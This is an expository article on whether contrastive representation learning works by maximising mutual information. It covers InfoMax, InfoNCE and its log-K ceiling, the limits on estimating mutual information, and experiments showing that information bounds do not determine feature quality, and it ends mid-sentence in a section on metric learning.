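# Contrastive representation learning as information maximisation, and the limits of that view

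## What contrastive learning does and what information maximisation means

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data to give similar outputs for two versions of the same item and different outputs for different items. People use it when raw data are plentiful but labels are slow or expensive to make, as with photographs, speech and video. The standard explanation of its success, from information theory, is that training maximises mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one version of an item reduces uncertainty about the other.

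Suppose a folder holds 10,000 unlabelled photographs, split equally among spaniels, huskies, tankers and sailing boats. An *encoder* is a neural network that turns each photograph into a vector, perhaps a few thousand numbers long, called the photograph's *representation*. A useful encoder would give two photographs of huskies nearby vectors, even though very few of their pixels match.

The usual recipe for images, described in *Contrastive Representation Learning* (Le-Khac, Healy and Smeaton, 2020), starts with a batch of photographs and makes two randomly altered copies of each. The alterations, such as cropping, blurring and shifting the colours, are called *augmentations*, and each altered copy is a *view*. Two views of the same photograph form a *positive pair*, and views of two different photographs form a *negative pair*. The same encoder processes every view, and a small extra network,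 the projection head, maps each representation to a vector of length one. The training loss falls when positive pairs have similar vectors and negative pairs have dissimilar ones. The augmentations have to be fairly strong, since otherwise the network could match two views by a low-level cue such as a shared colour tone. After training, engineers discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

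Because the recipe doesn't use labels, it treats images of two different huskies as a negative pair, and training pushes their representations apart. A negative pair whose images show the same kind of subject is called a *false negative*. If four kinds of subject are equally common, about a quarter of negative pairs are false negatives.

A *downstream task* is something somebody later wants to do with the folder, such as sorting dogs from ships. To find out how well the encoder serves that task, researchers freeze the encoder, collect some labels, and train a simple linear classifier, called a *linear probe*, on the representations. The probe's accuracy is the usual measure of their quality. A more powerful classifier might score higher, but *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) points out that using one would defeat the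 purpose of learning a representation that makes later tasks easy to learn from few examples.

The downstream task is usually unknown during training, though, and there is no obvious quantity to optimise instead. A natural candidate is the amount of information the representation keeps.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable measures uncertainty about its value. For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, it is

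$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. The subject of a photograph in the folder has four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits: two yes-or-no questions settle it. (Many papers use natural logarithms, which give nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

Mutual information compares how often two values occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

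$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = H(X)+H(Y)-H(X,Y).$$

For continuous variables, an integral replaces the sum. As a numerical example, suppose every photograph is cut into a top half and a bottom half, each containing only two facts. The top half shows the subject (one of the four kinds) and whether the sky is clear or overcast. The bottom half shows the subject and whether the foreground is light or dark. Two separate coin tosses determine the sky and the foreground.

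Each half then has eight equally likely states, or 3 bits of entropy. The two halves together have sixteen, or 4 bits, so the mutual information is 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 bits, which is the information that identifies the subject. The first form of the formula gives the same answer. Any given matching top and bottom occur together with probability 1/16. A top and a bottom picked independently at random would form the same combination with probability 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64. The combination is therefore four times as likely in a true pair as in a random one, and the base-2 logarithm of four is 2. This factor of four is the *density ratio*, its logarithm is the *pointwise mutual information*, and mutual information is the average of this logarithm over true pairs.

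Two properties of the measure do most of the work in what follows.

By the data-processing inequality, if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$, so processing $Y$ cannot add information about $X$. An encoder that reduces the top half to "dog" or "ship" cuts the information shared with the bottom half from 2 bits to 1, and no later computation on the encoder's output can recover the breed.

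An invertible transformation leaves mutual information unchanged because, by the data processing inequality, neither transforming $X$ nor transforming it back can raise the information. If we encrypt every top half with one fixed key, it still shares exactly 2 bits with the bottom half, although a linear probe on the encrypted file would probably do little better than guessing. Mutual information measures what could be recovered in principle, with no limit on computation. Tschannen and colleagues based experiments on the gap between this and what a simple probe can recover, using encoders that are invertible by design.

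### Linsker's principle and its constraints

Ralph Linsker, at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center, arrived at information maximisation by modelling the visual system. He had trained layered networks of model cells with a Hebb-type rule, which adjusts each connection according to how the activity at its two ends correlates, and found that some cells came to respond to contrast and to the orientation of edges, much like cells in the first stages of mammalian vision. He wanted to know what the rule was optimising. *Towards an Organizing Principle for a Layered Perceptual Network*, a paper for a November 1987 conference, proposed that a layer's connections should develop so that its outputs, taken together, convey as much information as possible about its inputs. Linsker called this maximum information preservation, or infomax, which machine-learning papers now write as InfoMax.

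The quantity to be maximised is the mutual information between input $L$ and output $M$, which Linsker split as $H(M) - H(M\mid L)$. The first term is large when the layer uses all its possible outputs equally often. The second is the uncertainty about the output once the input is known, and is small when noise rarely changes the output. In his simplest model, the input is a point on a plane, noise shifts it slightly, and the output is the region where it lands. If the noise is low and the inputs are evenly spread, the best map divides the plane into regions of equal area with the shortest possible borders.

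Linsker concluded that, by this criterion, such a map should encode the attributes that vary most relative to the noise. The criterion does not depend on any task, so in the folder of photographs, a large change in the brightness of the sky would take precedence over a slight difference between two breeds, even if the task were to tell the breeds apart.

The principle also came with conditions from the beginning. The abstract of Linsker (1988), in *Self-organization in a perceptual network*, the article that later work usually cites, has the information maximised "subject to certain constraints". The reason is plain in the linear case, which Linsker, in *An Application of the Principle of Maximum Information Preservation to Linear Systems*, worked out in full. For a single cell with one input of variance $q$, a connection of weight $c$ and output noise of variance $B$, the information is

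$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{c^2 q}{B}\right).$$

With $q = B = 1$, a weight of 1 gives 0.5 bits, a weight of 10 gives 3.3 and a weight of 100 gives 6.6. Larger weights always give more information, so a cell can increase it without learning anything specific about its input. Linsker therefore fixed the sum of squared weights for each cell. He conceded that this constraint was "quite arbitrary" and showed that putting the noise on the input lines gives the same solutions without the constraint.

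Even with the constraint, the optimum is not unique. Linsker's *Deriving Receptive Fields Using An Optimal Encoding Criterion* shows that, in a linear network, a filter that responds to one small patch of the input can preserve exactly as much information as a filter spread across the whole input. Adding a small nonlinearity to the network broke the tie by giving the localised filter a higher score on inputs that contain localised features. The solution therefore already depended on the architecture as well as the information criterion.

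*An Information-Maximization Approach to Blind Separation and Blind Deconvolution* (Bell and Sejnowski, 1995) applies the principle to nonlinear units without noise. Without noise, the information between a continuous input and an invertible function of it may be infinite, and one way around this is to maximise the entropy of the output instead. The network separated mixtures of up to ten speakers into individual voices. Information maximisation was useful here, but the problem had a special structure, in which the inputs were mixtures of independent sources.

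### From one input to two views

Suzanna Becker and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, had meanwhile changed what the information was about. *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms* (Becker and Hinton, 1992) assumes that different parts of a scene have common causes, so one part can supply the teaching signal for another. A random-dot stereogram is a pair of dot patterns in which the depth of a surface appears only as small sideways shifts between the left and right images. They trained two small networks, each receiving an adjacent patch of both images, to produce outputs that agreed.

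Agreement alone fails. As Becker and Hinton, in *Learning to Make Coherent Predictions in Domains with Discontinuities*, explain, minimising the squared difference between the two outputs usually drives both networks to the same constant, which agrees perfectly and carries no information. They maximised agreement relative to variation instead. For outputs $a$ and $b$, with $V$ the variance over the training cases, the measure is

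$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{V(a+b)}{V(a-b)}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same Gaussian signal plus independent Gaussian noise, this equals the mutual information between the signal and the average of the two outputs. Depth was the only property coherent across the patches, and the networks learned to output it without any built-in knowledge of a third dimension. A further layer learned to predict the depth of one patch from its two neighbours on each side. For cubic surfaces, its weights were −0.147, 0.675, 0.656 and −0.131, compared with ideal values of −0.167, 0.667, 0.667 and −0.167. In contrastive learning, the negative pairs rule out a constant output, as the variance ratio did here.

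Becker and Hinton noted that their procedure ignores any information in the input that is not coherent across space, whereas Linsker's InfoMax is meant to capture all the input's information.

The modern objective has the same shape. In the notation of Tschannen and colleagues, $X^{(1)}$ and $X^{(2)}$ are two views of an input $X$, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are encoders (often one and the same), and training looks for

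$$\max_{g_1,\,g_2}\; I\big(g_1(X^{(1)});\,g_2(X^{(2)})\big).$$

The link to InfoMax is the data-processing inequality, used twice. Write $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ for the two representations. Both come from $X$, and $Z_2$ has no connection with $Z_1$ except through $X$ (with random augmentations, this requires an independent draw for each view). So $Z_2$ cannot carry more information about $Z_1$ than $X$ does. And $Z_1$ is what remains of the pair $(Z_1, Z_2)$ after dropping $Z_2$, which is a kind of processing, so it cannot carry more information about $X$ than the pair does. Hence

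$$I(Z_1;Z_2)\;\le\;I(X;Z_1)\;\le\;I\big(X;(Z_1,Z_2)\big).$$

The left side is the two-view objective, and the right side is what InfoMax would maximise if the representation were the pair. For the halved photographs, if the encoders keep all the information, the three quantities are 2, 3 and 4 bits.

The two-view objective is a lower bound on the InfoMax objective, and it can reach its maximum when InfoMax does not. An encoder that keeps only the subject, and drops the sky and foreground, scores 2 bits on the two-view objective, the same as an encoder that keeps everything. InfoMax scores it far lower, because it keeps only 2 of the 4 bits of information about the photograph. The discarded bits don't help to sort dogs from ships, but they are the only ones that matter for sorting photographs by weather. The choice of views determines which information counts towards the two-view objective,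 and the sky would have counted too if it had been visible in both halves.

The freedom to choose views is one of two practical advantages that Tschannen and colleagues give for the two-view form. Views can be two colour channels, a whole image and a patch of it, or the earlier and later parts of a sequence. The other advantage is that information has to be estimated only between short representations, not raw images. This estimation is still hard in high dimensions. Most systems use the InfoNCE loss, which trains the model to pick a view's true partner from a set of candidates.

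### Two open questions

Recent papers use the information account. *Maximizing Incremental Information Entropy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) contains a lemma on the equivalence of minimising InfoNCE and maximising mutual information. *A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive Learning* (2026) extends the analysis from contrasts between items to contrasts between the features of a representation. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) uses the principle to design a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. The model learns its internal states by maximising their information about future observations, so it does not need to reconstruct every pixel.

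However, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. A small modification made its estimates much more accurate but did not improve performance on downstream tasks. They conclude that contrastive learning benefits from learning structured density ratios rather than from estimating mutual information accurately. This leaves open whether maximising information explains why contrastive learning works, or whether the explanation lies in the loss, the architecture and the choice of pairs.

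The other question concerns the augmentations. Chen and Yang (2025), in *Mutual Information Guided Visual Contrastive Learning*, observe that their design still rests on human hypotheses, such as the idea that shifting colours imitates changes in lighting, and propose choosing positive pairs by measured mutual information instead. The hypotheses can be wrong for a given task. An augmentation is *label-preserving* if it never changes the class that the task asks about, and the *labelling error* is the probability that a view has lost its original's class. Shifting colours preserves the label when the task is to tell dogs from ships, but can change it when the task is to tell a golden spaniel from a black one. Cropping can lose the label even when the task is to tell dogs from ships. If one crop of a photograph contains a husky and another contains only the lawn behind it, training still treats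 the two as a positive pair.

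## Contrastive predictive coding and the InfoNCE bound

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced the InfoNCE loss in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, as part of a method for learning from sequences. They wanted an encoder to keep what distant parts of a signal have in common, such as the phonemes in speech or the objects in an image, and to drop local detail. Predicting the raw signal works against this aim because most of the signal is detail. They point out that an image may contain thousands of bits, while a label for one of 1,024 categories contains only 10. Their model therefore predicts a short vector that represents a future part of the sequence, and the prediction only has to be accurate enough to distinguish that vector from a set of others.

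### From a recording to a guessing game

For speech, the procedure has four steps.

1. An encoder reads the waveform and outputs one vector, $z_t$, for every 10 milliseconds of sound.
2. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence item by item and keeps a running state, condenses all the vectors up to time $t$ into one context vector $c_t$ of 256 numbers.
3. For each of the next 12 time steps, a critic (the function that scores how well two things match) scores the true future segment and some random segments from the batch. If a segment has vector $z$, its score as the segment $s$ steps ahead is $\exp(z^\top W_s c_t)$, where $W_s$ is a learned matrix for that distance.
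4. Training adjusts the encoder, the recurrent network and the matrices together, so that the true segment receives as large a share of the total score as possible.

Van den Oord and colleagues trained this model on 100 hours of read speech from 251 speakers and fitted linear probes to the context vectors. One probe identified the phone (one of 41 speech sounds) in 64.6% of cases, compared with 27.6% for an untrained network and 74.6% for the same architecture trained on labels. Another identified the speaker in 97.4% of cases. A classifier with one hidden layer raised the phone accuracy to 72.5%, so the context vectors contained phone information that the linear probe could not extract.

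Phone accuracy depended heavily on how far ahead the model predicted. When it predicted only two steps ahead, accuracy was 28.5%, hardly better than without training, presumably because local smoothness is enough to guess the next 20 milliseconds. For images, the model predicted lower rows of a grid of patches from the rows above. A linear probe then correctly classified 48.7% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. That was nine points above the best earlier result for learning without labels.

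### The loss and the critic that minimises it

The time indices can go. Let $c$ be the context and $x_1,\dots,x_K$ the candidates. One of them, at a random position $d$, is the true partner, a draw from $p(x\mid c)$. The other $K-1$ are negatives, independent draws from the overall distribution $p(x)$. For a critic $f$ with positive values, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_K(f) = -\,\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{f(x_d,c)}{\sum_{j=1}^K f(x_j,c)}\right].$$

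The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the correct candidate, so InfoNCE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for choosing among $K$ candidates. If the critic gives every candidate the same score, the loss is $\log K$, which is 2 bits for four candidates.

Bayes' rule gives the best possible critic. Before we look at the candidates, each position is equally likely to hold the true partner. If position $i$ holds it, the candidates have probability $p(x_i\mid c)\prod_{j\neq i}p(x_j)$. Dividing by $\prod_j p(x_j)$, which is the same for every $i$, leaves

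$$r(x_i,c)=\frac{p(x_i\mid c)}{p(x_i)},$$

which is the density ratio of the previous section. The correct probability for position $i$ is therefore $r(x_i,c)$ divided by the sum of the ratios. A loss of this type is lowest when the model's probabilities are the correct ones, so the best critic is proportional to the density ratio, whatever the number of negatives.

InfoNCE fixes the density ratio only up to a factor that may differ from context to context, because multiplying all the scores for one context by the same number leaves the fraction unchanged. Ryu and colleagues removed this freedom by adding what they call an anchor, an extra option in the multiple-choice question meaning that none of the candidates is the true partner. Because this option has a fixed score, the other scores have to be right in absolute terms.

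The density ratio depends on how often two views occur together relative to chance, not on labels. Suppose that in the folder of spaniels, huskies, tankers and sailing boats, a random crop of a dog photograph misses the dog one time in five and shows only lawn. Then 20% of crops show a husky and 10% show lawn. A husky view followed by a lawn view makes up 4% of positive pairs, twice the 2% expected by chance. The optimal critic therefore scores the two as a match, with half the score it gives two views of a husky. Even a perfectly trained critic learns which views the augmentations bring together, and whether this agrees with a given set of classes depends on the augmentations.

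### Why the loss bounds mutual information

The InfoNCE value is $V_K(f)=\log K-\mathcal L_K(f)$, the improvement in loss over a uniform guess. The fraction in the loss is at most 1, so the loss is never negative and the value never exceeds $\log K$.

To compare the value with mutual information, put the best critic into the formula:

$$V_K(r)=\mathbb E\big[\log r(x_d,c)\big]-\mathbb E\Big[\log\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K r(x_j,c)\Big].$$

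The average of $\log r$ over true pairs is the mutual information $I(X;C)$. What remains is to show that the subtracted term cannot be negative. Call $M$ the distribution of the candidates in the game, which is an equal mixture of $K$ arrangements, one for each position of the true partner. Call $Q$ the distribution of $K$ unrelated draws. By the calculation above, a set of candidates is $\frac1K\sum_j r(x_j,c)$ times as likely under $M$ as under $Q$. The subtracted term is therefore the average, over draws from $M$, of the logarithm of this likelihood ratio. That average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(M\,\|\,Q)$, which is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. So, with the divergence averaged over contexts,

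$$V_K(f)\;\le\;V_K(r)\;=\;I(X;C)-D(M\,\|\,Q)\;\le\;I(X;C).$$

As $K$ grows, the average of the ratios settles near 1, the divergence shrinks to zero and the bound becomes tight.

The appendix of the 2018 paper derived the inequality less rigorously. Van den Oord and colleagues first replaced the sum of the ratios over the negatives by its expected value, $K-1$. Because the logarithm is concave, this overstates the loss, so a lower bound on the approximate loss is not necessarily a lower bound on the real one. They then replaced $1+(K-1)/r$ by $K/r$, which they took to be smaller. For an individual pair, that holds only where $p(x)\le p(x\mid c)$, and a true pair can violate this condition. The second step does hold on average over true pairs, but that does not fix the first. Sordoni, Dziri and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning*,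 note for this reason that the original derivation did not properly establish a bound.

Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, gave the first rigorous proof. They started from an older inequality, due to Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan and usually abbreviated NWJ, which holds for any positive function $g$:

$$I(X;C)\;\ge\;1+\mathbb E_{\text{true pairs}}[\log g]-\mathbb E_{\text{chance pairs}}[g].$$

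The function $g$ can also depend on extra, unrelated candidates, since they add no information. Poole and colleagues took $g$ to be one candidate's score divided by the average score of all $K$. Under chance pairing, the candidates are statistically alike, so $g$ averages 1 and cancels the 1 in front, leaving the InfoNCE value on the right. This argument needs no approximation and works for any critic. In an appendix, they also derived the identity with the divergence term for the case where the conditional distribution is known.

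Since the critic takes only representations as input, the same proof shows that $\log_2 K$ minus the loss is a lower bound on the information that the representations share. If a model reaches a loss of 1 bit with $K = 64$ candidates, its representations share at least 5 bits. A high loss doesn't imply that they share little information, because the critic may be poor or $K$ too small.

### An example with 2 bits

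When the photographs are cut into top and bottom halves and the encoder keeps only the subject of each half, the two representations share a label with four equally likely values, so their mutual information is 2 bits. With a top half as the context and bottom halves as the candidates, the density ratio is 4 if the subjects agree and 0 if they don't.

The best critic can rule out every candidate with a different subject but has to split its guess evenly among the rest. If $B$ of the negatives happen to show the right subject, the true partner gets probability $1/(1+B)$ and the loss is $\log_2(1+B)$. Each negative shows the right subject with probability 1/4, so $B$ has a binomial distribution with $K-1$ trials, and

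$$V_K=\log_2 K-\mathbb E\big[\log_2(1+B)\big],\qquad B\sim\text{Binomial}\big(K-1,\tfrac14\big).$$

With four candidates, $B$ is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 27/64, 27/64, 9/64 and 1/64. The average loss is 0.68 bits, so the InfoNCE bound is $\log_2 4 - 0.68 = 1.32$ bits.

| Candidates $K$ | Ceiling $\log_2 K$ (bits) | Best InfoNCE value (bits) | True information (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
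| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.32 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.68 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.85 | 2 |
| 64 | 6 | 1.97 | 2 |

At $K=4$ the ceiling equals the true information, but the best value is only two thirds of it. The missing 0.68 bits are entirely due to false negatives. If the representation contains only the subject, a second husky among the candidates is indistinguishable from the true partner. More candidates bring more false negatives, but the ceiling rises slightly faster than the loss they cause. For large $K$, the gap between the best value and the true information roughly halves each time $K$ doubles.

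### What InfoNCE measures instead

The best value has an exact meaning for every $K$. Write $P_i$ for the arrangement with the true partner in position $i$. Ryu and colleagues show that

$$V_K(r)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K D\big(P_i\,\|\,M\big),$$

which they call the $K$-way Jensen–Shannon divergence. In other words, it is the information that the candidates carry about which position holds the true partner, given the context. InfoNCE bounds this quantity tightly, because the best critic reaches it. It bounds mutual information only loosely, since for finite $K$ even the best critic falls short whenever the two variables share any information at all.

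The difference is negligible for small amounts of information and many candidates, as in the last row of the table, but not for large amounts of information. Suppose one encoder extracts from every view the exact identity of its photograph among the 10,000 in the folder, so that two views share 13.3 bits. Another only sorts the photographs into 1,000 groups of ten, so that two views share about 10 bits. With 64 independently drawn candidates, the best InfoNCE values are 5.99 and 5.94 bits. The encoders differ by 3.3 bits in mutual information but by less than 0.06 bits in the loss, because in about 94% of games none of the 63 negatives comes from the same group as the true partner, and the coarser encoder can then identify the partner too.

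Training slows down near the ceiling for the same reason. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2021) call this the log-K curse in *Simpler, Faster, Stronger*. The gradient pushes the true partner's score up and every candidate's score down, each with a weight equal to that candidate's share of the total score. Once the true partner has nearly the whole share, the upward and downward pushes on it cancel and the negatives have almost no weight. In the low-precision arithmetic common in deep learning, rounding errors can then be larger than the remaining gradient. Chen and colleagues take the true partner out of the denominator, so the weights of the negatives always add up to 1 and the most confusable negatives get the most weight.

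Sordoni and colleagues go around the ceiling by splitting the information into pieces. If $x'$ is a partial version of the view $x$, with some pixels masked for example, then

$$I(x;y)=I(x';y)+I(x;y\mid x'),$$

and each term gets its own InfoNCE game with its own ceiling of $\log K$. In the game for the conditional term, the negatives have to agree with what $x'$ already reveals. If $x'$ reveals that the subject is a husky, the model has to find the true partner among other huskies. In one experiment on dialogue, they generated such negatives with the language model GPT-2, conditioned on the latest utterance alone. Human judges found the resulting replies more relevant than those from ordinary InfoNCE 42% of the time and less relevant 37% of the time, a difference that could be chance ($p=0.09$).

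### A limit on every guaranteed lower bound

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that no bound can avoid such a ceiling without assumptions about the data. If a method takes $N$ sampled pairs and outputs a number that, for every possible distribution, is below the true mutual information with probability at least 99%, then for any distribution and $N\ge 50$, its output is at most $2\ln N+5$ nats with probability at least 96%, however large the true mutual information is.

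The idea is easiest to see in a companion theorem about the divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$, which equals mutual information when $p$ is the distribution of true pairs and $q$ that of chance pairs. Suppose we know $p$ perfectly but have only $N\ge2$ samples from $q$. Let $q'$ be the mixture formed by replacing a share $1/N$ of $q$ with $p$. Since $q'$ is at least $p/N$ everywhere, $D(p\,\|\,q')$ is at most $\ln N$. But $N$ samples from $q'$ have at least a one-in-four chance of including none from the $p$ share, in which case they are distributed exactly like samples from $q$. A method that returns a value above $\ln N$ for $q$ must therefore do so at least a quarter as often for $q'$, where that value is too high. So if the method overstates the divergence with probability at most $\delta$ for any distributions, its estimate for $q$ is at most $\ln N$ with probability at least $1-4\delta$, however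 large the true divergence is.

With a million pairs, one can certify at most about 33 nats (47 bits) of mutual information. Certifying 200 bits would take around $10^{29}$ pairs. InfoNCE stays much lower in practice because its ceiling depends on the number of candidates in each game. With 64 candidates, it never exceeds 6 bits, no matter how many batches one averages. McAllester and Stratos's theorem also contradicted a published guarantee for MINE, a popular neural estimator, and they traced the conflict to a misapplied inequality in the earlier proof.

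This limit applies to lower bounds that must hold for every possible distribution. Someone who assumes that the data are Gaussian, for example, can rule out the decoy and certify much more information. Another option is to give up the guarantee. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other, which yields neither a lower nor an upper bound but can give sensible estimates when the mutual information is large.

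### Bias against variance

Estimators without the $\log K$ ceiling rely on an average that is hard to estimate from samples. The NWJ inequality becomes an equality when $g$ is the density ratio, so its estimate has no built-in bias. However, it requires the average of the density ratio over chance pairs. That average is always 1, but when the information is large, almost all of it comes from very rare pairs with very large ratios. MINE needs a similar average.

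Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, quantified the effect. Even with a perfect critic, the variance of the NWJ estimate from $n$ chance pairs is at least

$$\frac{e^{I}-1}{n},$$

with $I$ in nats, and they derive a matching result for MINE as $n$ grows. For the four kinds of subject, $e^I$ is 4, so 64 pairs give a minimum variance of 3/64 and a standard deviation of about 0.2 nats, which is tolerable. For the encoder that identifies each of the 10,000 photographs, $e^I$ is 10,000 and the standard deviation is at least 12.5 nats, larger than the 9.2 nats one is trying to measure. Keeping the variance steady would take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the information. InfoNCE needs an exponentially large batch as well, to reduce its bias rather than its variance.

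Poole and colleagues compared the estimators on pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian variables, whose true mutual information can be calculated from a formula. They tuned each estimator separately and used batches of up to 512, the size at which the InfoNCE ceiling is 6.2 nats. They also tested a blend of InfoNCE and NWJ that raises the ceiling but adds some variance.

| True information (nats) | InfoNCE | NWJ | Blend |
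| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 8.9 |

With the true conditional distribution, the NWJ estimator was accurate at every level of mutual information from 2.0 to 10.0. Knowing this distribution thus helped far more than using a better bound, as one would expect from McAllester and Stratos's theorem.

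Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, clips extreme density ratios before averaging them. On a version of the Gaussian task with a nonlinear distortion, its variance was nearly a hundred times smaller than that of NWJ, with a similar bias. In *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, Lee and Rhee (2024) tested estimators on Gaussian data, images and text, with true mutual information from 2 to 10 bits. On the Gaussian data, all of them did about equally well at 2 bits, but at 10 bits the mean squared error was 18.4 for InfoNCE, 8.9 for NWJ, 2.0 for MINE and 1.3 for the best version of SMILE. SMILE also did well on text, but NWJ and MINE beat it on images when the true information was large. On the same benchmark, the anchored version of InfoNCE by Ryu and colleagues followed the true values most closely.

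Nobody knows the true mutual information for natural images, so Song and Ermon checked whether the estimates obey its basic rules. They estimated the information between an image and its top rows on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images. InfoNCE and SMILE correctly gave about zero for unrelated inputs, and their estimates correctly did not rise when the input gained a redundant processed copy. Two independent images should share twice as much information with their top rows as one image does. But when many rows were visible, InfoNCE, MINE and SMILE gave nearly the same figure for two images as for one. An estimator that modelled the distributions explicitly passed this doubling test almost perfectly but failed the other two. Song and Ermon concluded that the success of these objectives in representation learning might have little to do with mutual information.

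## Experiments that separate information from useful representations

Song and Ermon doubted that the usual estimators measure the information in natural images. Tschannen and colleagues asked whether more information would help even if we could measure it. They compared the quality of representations in experiments where every encoder had the same true mutual information, or where they could fix the estimate at a chosen value.

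Most of the experiments share one setup. Each image is a handwritten digit from MNIST, cut into top and bottom halves of 392 pixels each. One encoder receives the top half, another receives the bottom half, and training maximises either the InfoNCE value or the NWJ bound between the two outputs. The default critic is bilinear, with score $x^\top W y$ for a learned matrix $W$. A batch has 128 images, so the InfoNCE value cannot exceed $\ln 128 = 4.85$ nats. After training, a linear probe predicts the digit from the representation of the top half alone. A linear classifier on the raw pixels of the top half reaches about 85% accuracy, and small networks trained with labels reach about 94%.

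### Encoders that keep all the information

For the first test, Tschannen and colleagues used encoders that are invertible whatever their weights. Each of the 30 layers splits its input into two parts and shifts one part by an amount calculated from the other, so subtracting the same amount undoes the layer. Because invertible maps leave mutual information unchanged, the two representations always share as much information as the two halves of the digit. If we could train on the exact mutual information, every setting of the weights would be optimal and the gradient would be zero, so training would change nothing.

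In the experiment, the InfoNCE and NWJ estimates both rose during training, and the probe became more accurate than one trained on raw pixels. Training could not add information, so the improvement came from the gap between the estimated and true mutual information. A bilinear critic can only detect matches that show up in weighted products of coordinates, so its estimate rises when training rearranges the outputs to make matches show up that way. A linear probe is limited in a similar way, which is presumably why the same rearrangement helps it.

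The same architecture can also produce bad representations. Tschannen and colleagues trained an invertible encoder, without any information estimator, to make a linear classifier's task as hard as possible. They then trained a new classifier on the frozen encoder's output. The encoder started close to the identity function, so accuracy initially matched that of raw pixels but later fell below it. The mutual information between input and representation stayed at its maximum throughout.

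They add a thought experiment in which both encoders save their half of the digit in a lossless format such as PNG. All the information is still there, because anyone can decompress the file. But a linear classifier that reads the raw bits would probably do worse than one that reads pixels, because a given position in the file no longer corresponds to a given place in the image.

Unlike these encoders, the next ones could discard information. They were fully connected networks with skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output), initialised close to the identity function, so training began almost exactly at the maximum mutual information. The same random noise was added to both halves of each digit, which lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier on pixels to about 84%. Because the two halves shared this noise, an encoder that removed it would lower the mutual information.

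Again the estimates and the accuracy rose together, while the encoder became harder to invert. Tschannen and colleagues tracked its condition number, which compares how much the encoder stretches small input changes in its most and least sensitive directions. This number is 1 for the identity function, and it grew steadily during training. They infer that the encoder was strongly damping part of the noise. A large condition number doesn't prove that information was lost, since a map can shrink one direction a thousandfold and still be invertible in exact arithmetic. But training moved away from a solution that already maximised information, and the probe did better as a result.

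### Better bounds and worse features

If information were what mattered, a tighter bound on it should give better representations. Tighter bounds need a more flexible critic, so Tschannen and colleagues kept the encoder architecture fixed and compared three critics. The simplest was bilinear. The separable critic passed each representation through its own small network before taking the inner product, and the most flexible critic fed both representations together into a single network.

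With the most flexible critic, the probe barely beat raw pixels. The two simpler critics gave clearly better representations, and under the NWJ bound the bilinear critic gave the best ones despite having the loosest bound. For InfoNCE, all three critics came close to the 4.85-nat ceiling, so the values could not be used to compare their tightness. The simpler critics probably gave better representations because a flexible critic can match two representations even when their coordinates are badly arranged for a linear classifier. With a bilinear critic, the encoder has to arrange them well.

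The last experiment held the estimate constant. Tschannen and colleagues trained the encoders to reach a target value $t$ by minimising

$$\big|\,I_{\text{est}}\big(g_1(X^{(1)});\,g_2(X^{(2)})\big)-t\,\big|,$$

with $t=2$ in one set of runs and $t=4$ in another. They did this once with a fully connected encoder and once with a convolutional one, which applies the same small filters at every position of the image. Both architectures reached the targets, and the convolutional encoder gave clearly better representations. Both kinds of network reach about 94% when trained with labels, so the fully connected one was able to learn the task. The choice of architecture could matter more than the choice between InfoNCE and NWJ.

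The estimates are only lower bounds, so the two encoders may have differed in true information even though their estimates were equal. This experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the one with invertible encoders, where the true information was equal by construction. It does show that the estimate, which people train on and often report, doesn't determine the quality of the features.

### What the experiments refute

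The experiments refute the claim that high mutual information between views is sufficient for a good representation. One invertible encoder that does worse than pixels is a counterexample, even on small images.

A useful representation still has to contain information about the class, since no probe can recover the digit from a representation that has lost it. Maximising the bounds also helped in most of these experiments, but the results rule out the explanation that it helped by increasing the true information. Tschannen and colleagues conclude only that the success of these methods "cannot be attributed to the properties of MI ...".

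The setup also limits the findings. The networks were small, the task used half a digit, and the measure of quality was always a linear probe. Repeating the critic and architecture comparisons on CIFAR-10 led to similar conclusions, but the experiments don't show how much of a large system's performance is due to its architecture, its critic or its augmentations.

### InfoNCE as metric learning

Tschannen and colleagues propose another explanation, from metric learning. Researchers in this older field train a network so that distances between its outputs are meaningful. A typical training example has an anchor, a positive that should end up close to the anchor, and a negative that should end up further away. With labels, the positive is another item from the anchor's class. Without labels, one can use the structure of the data, for example by treating two patches of one image or two neighbouring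 video frames as anchor and positive.

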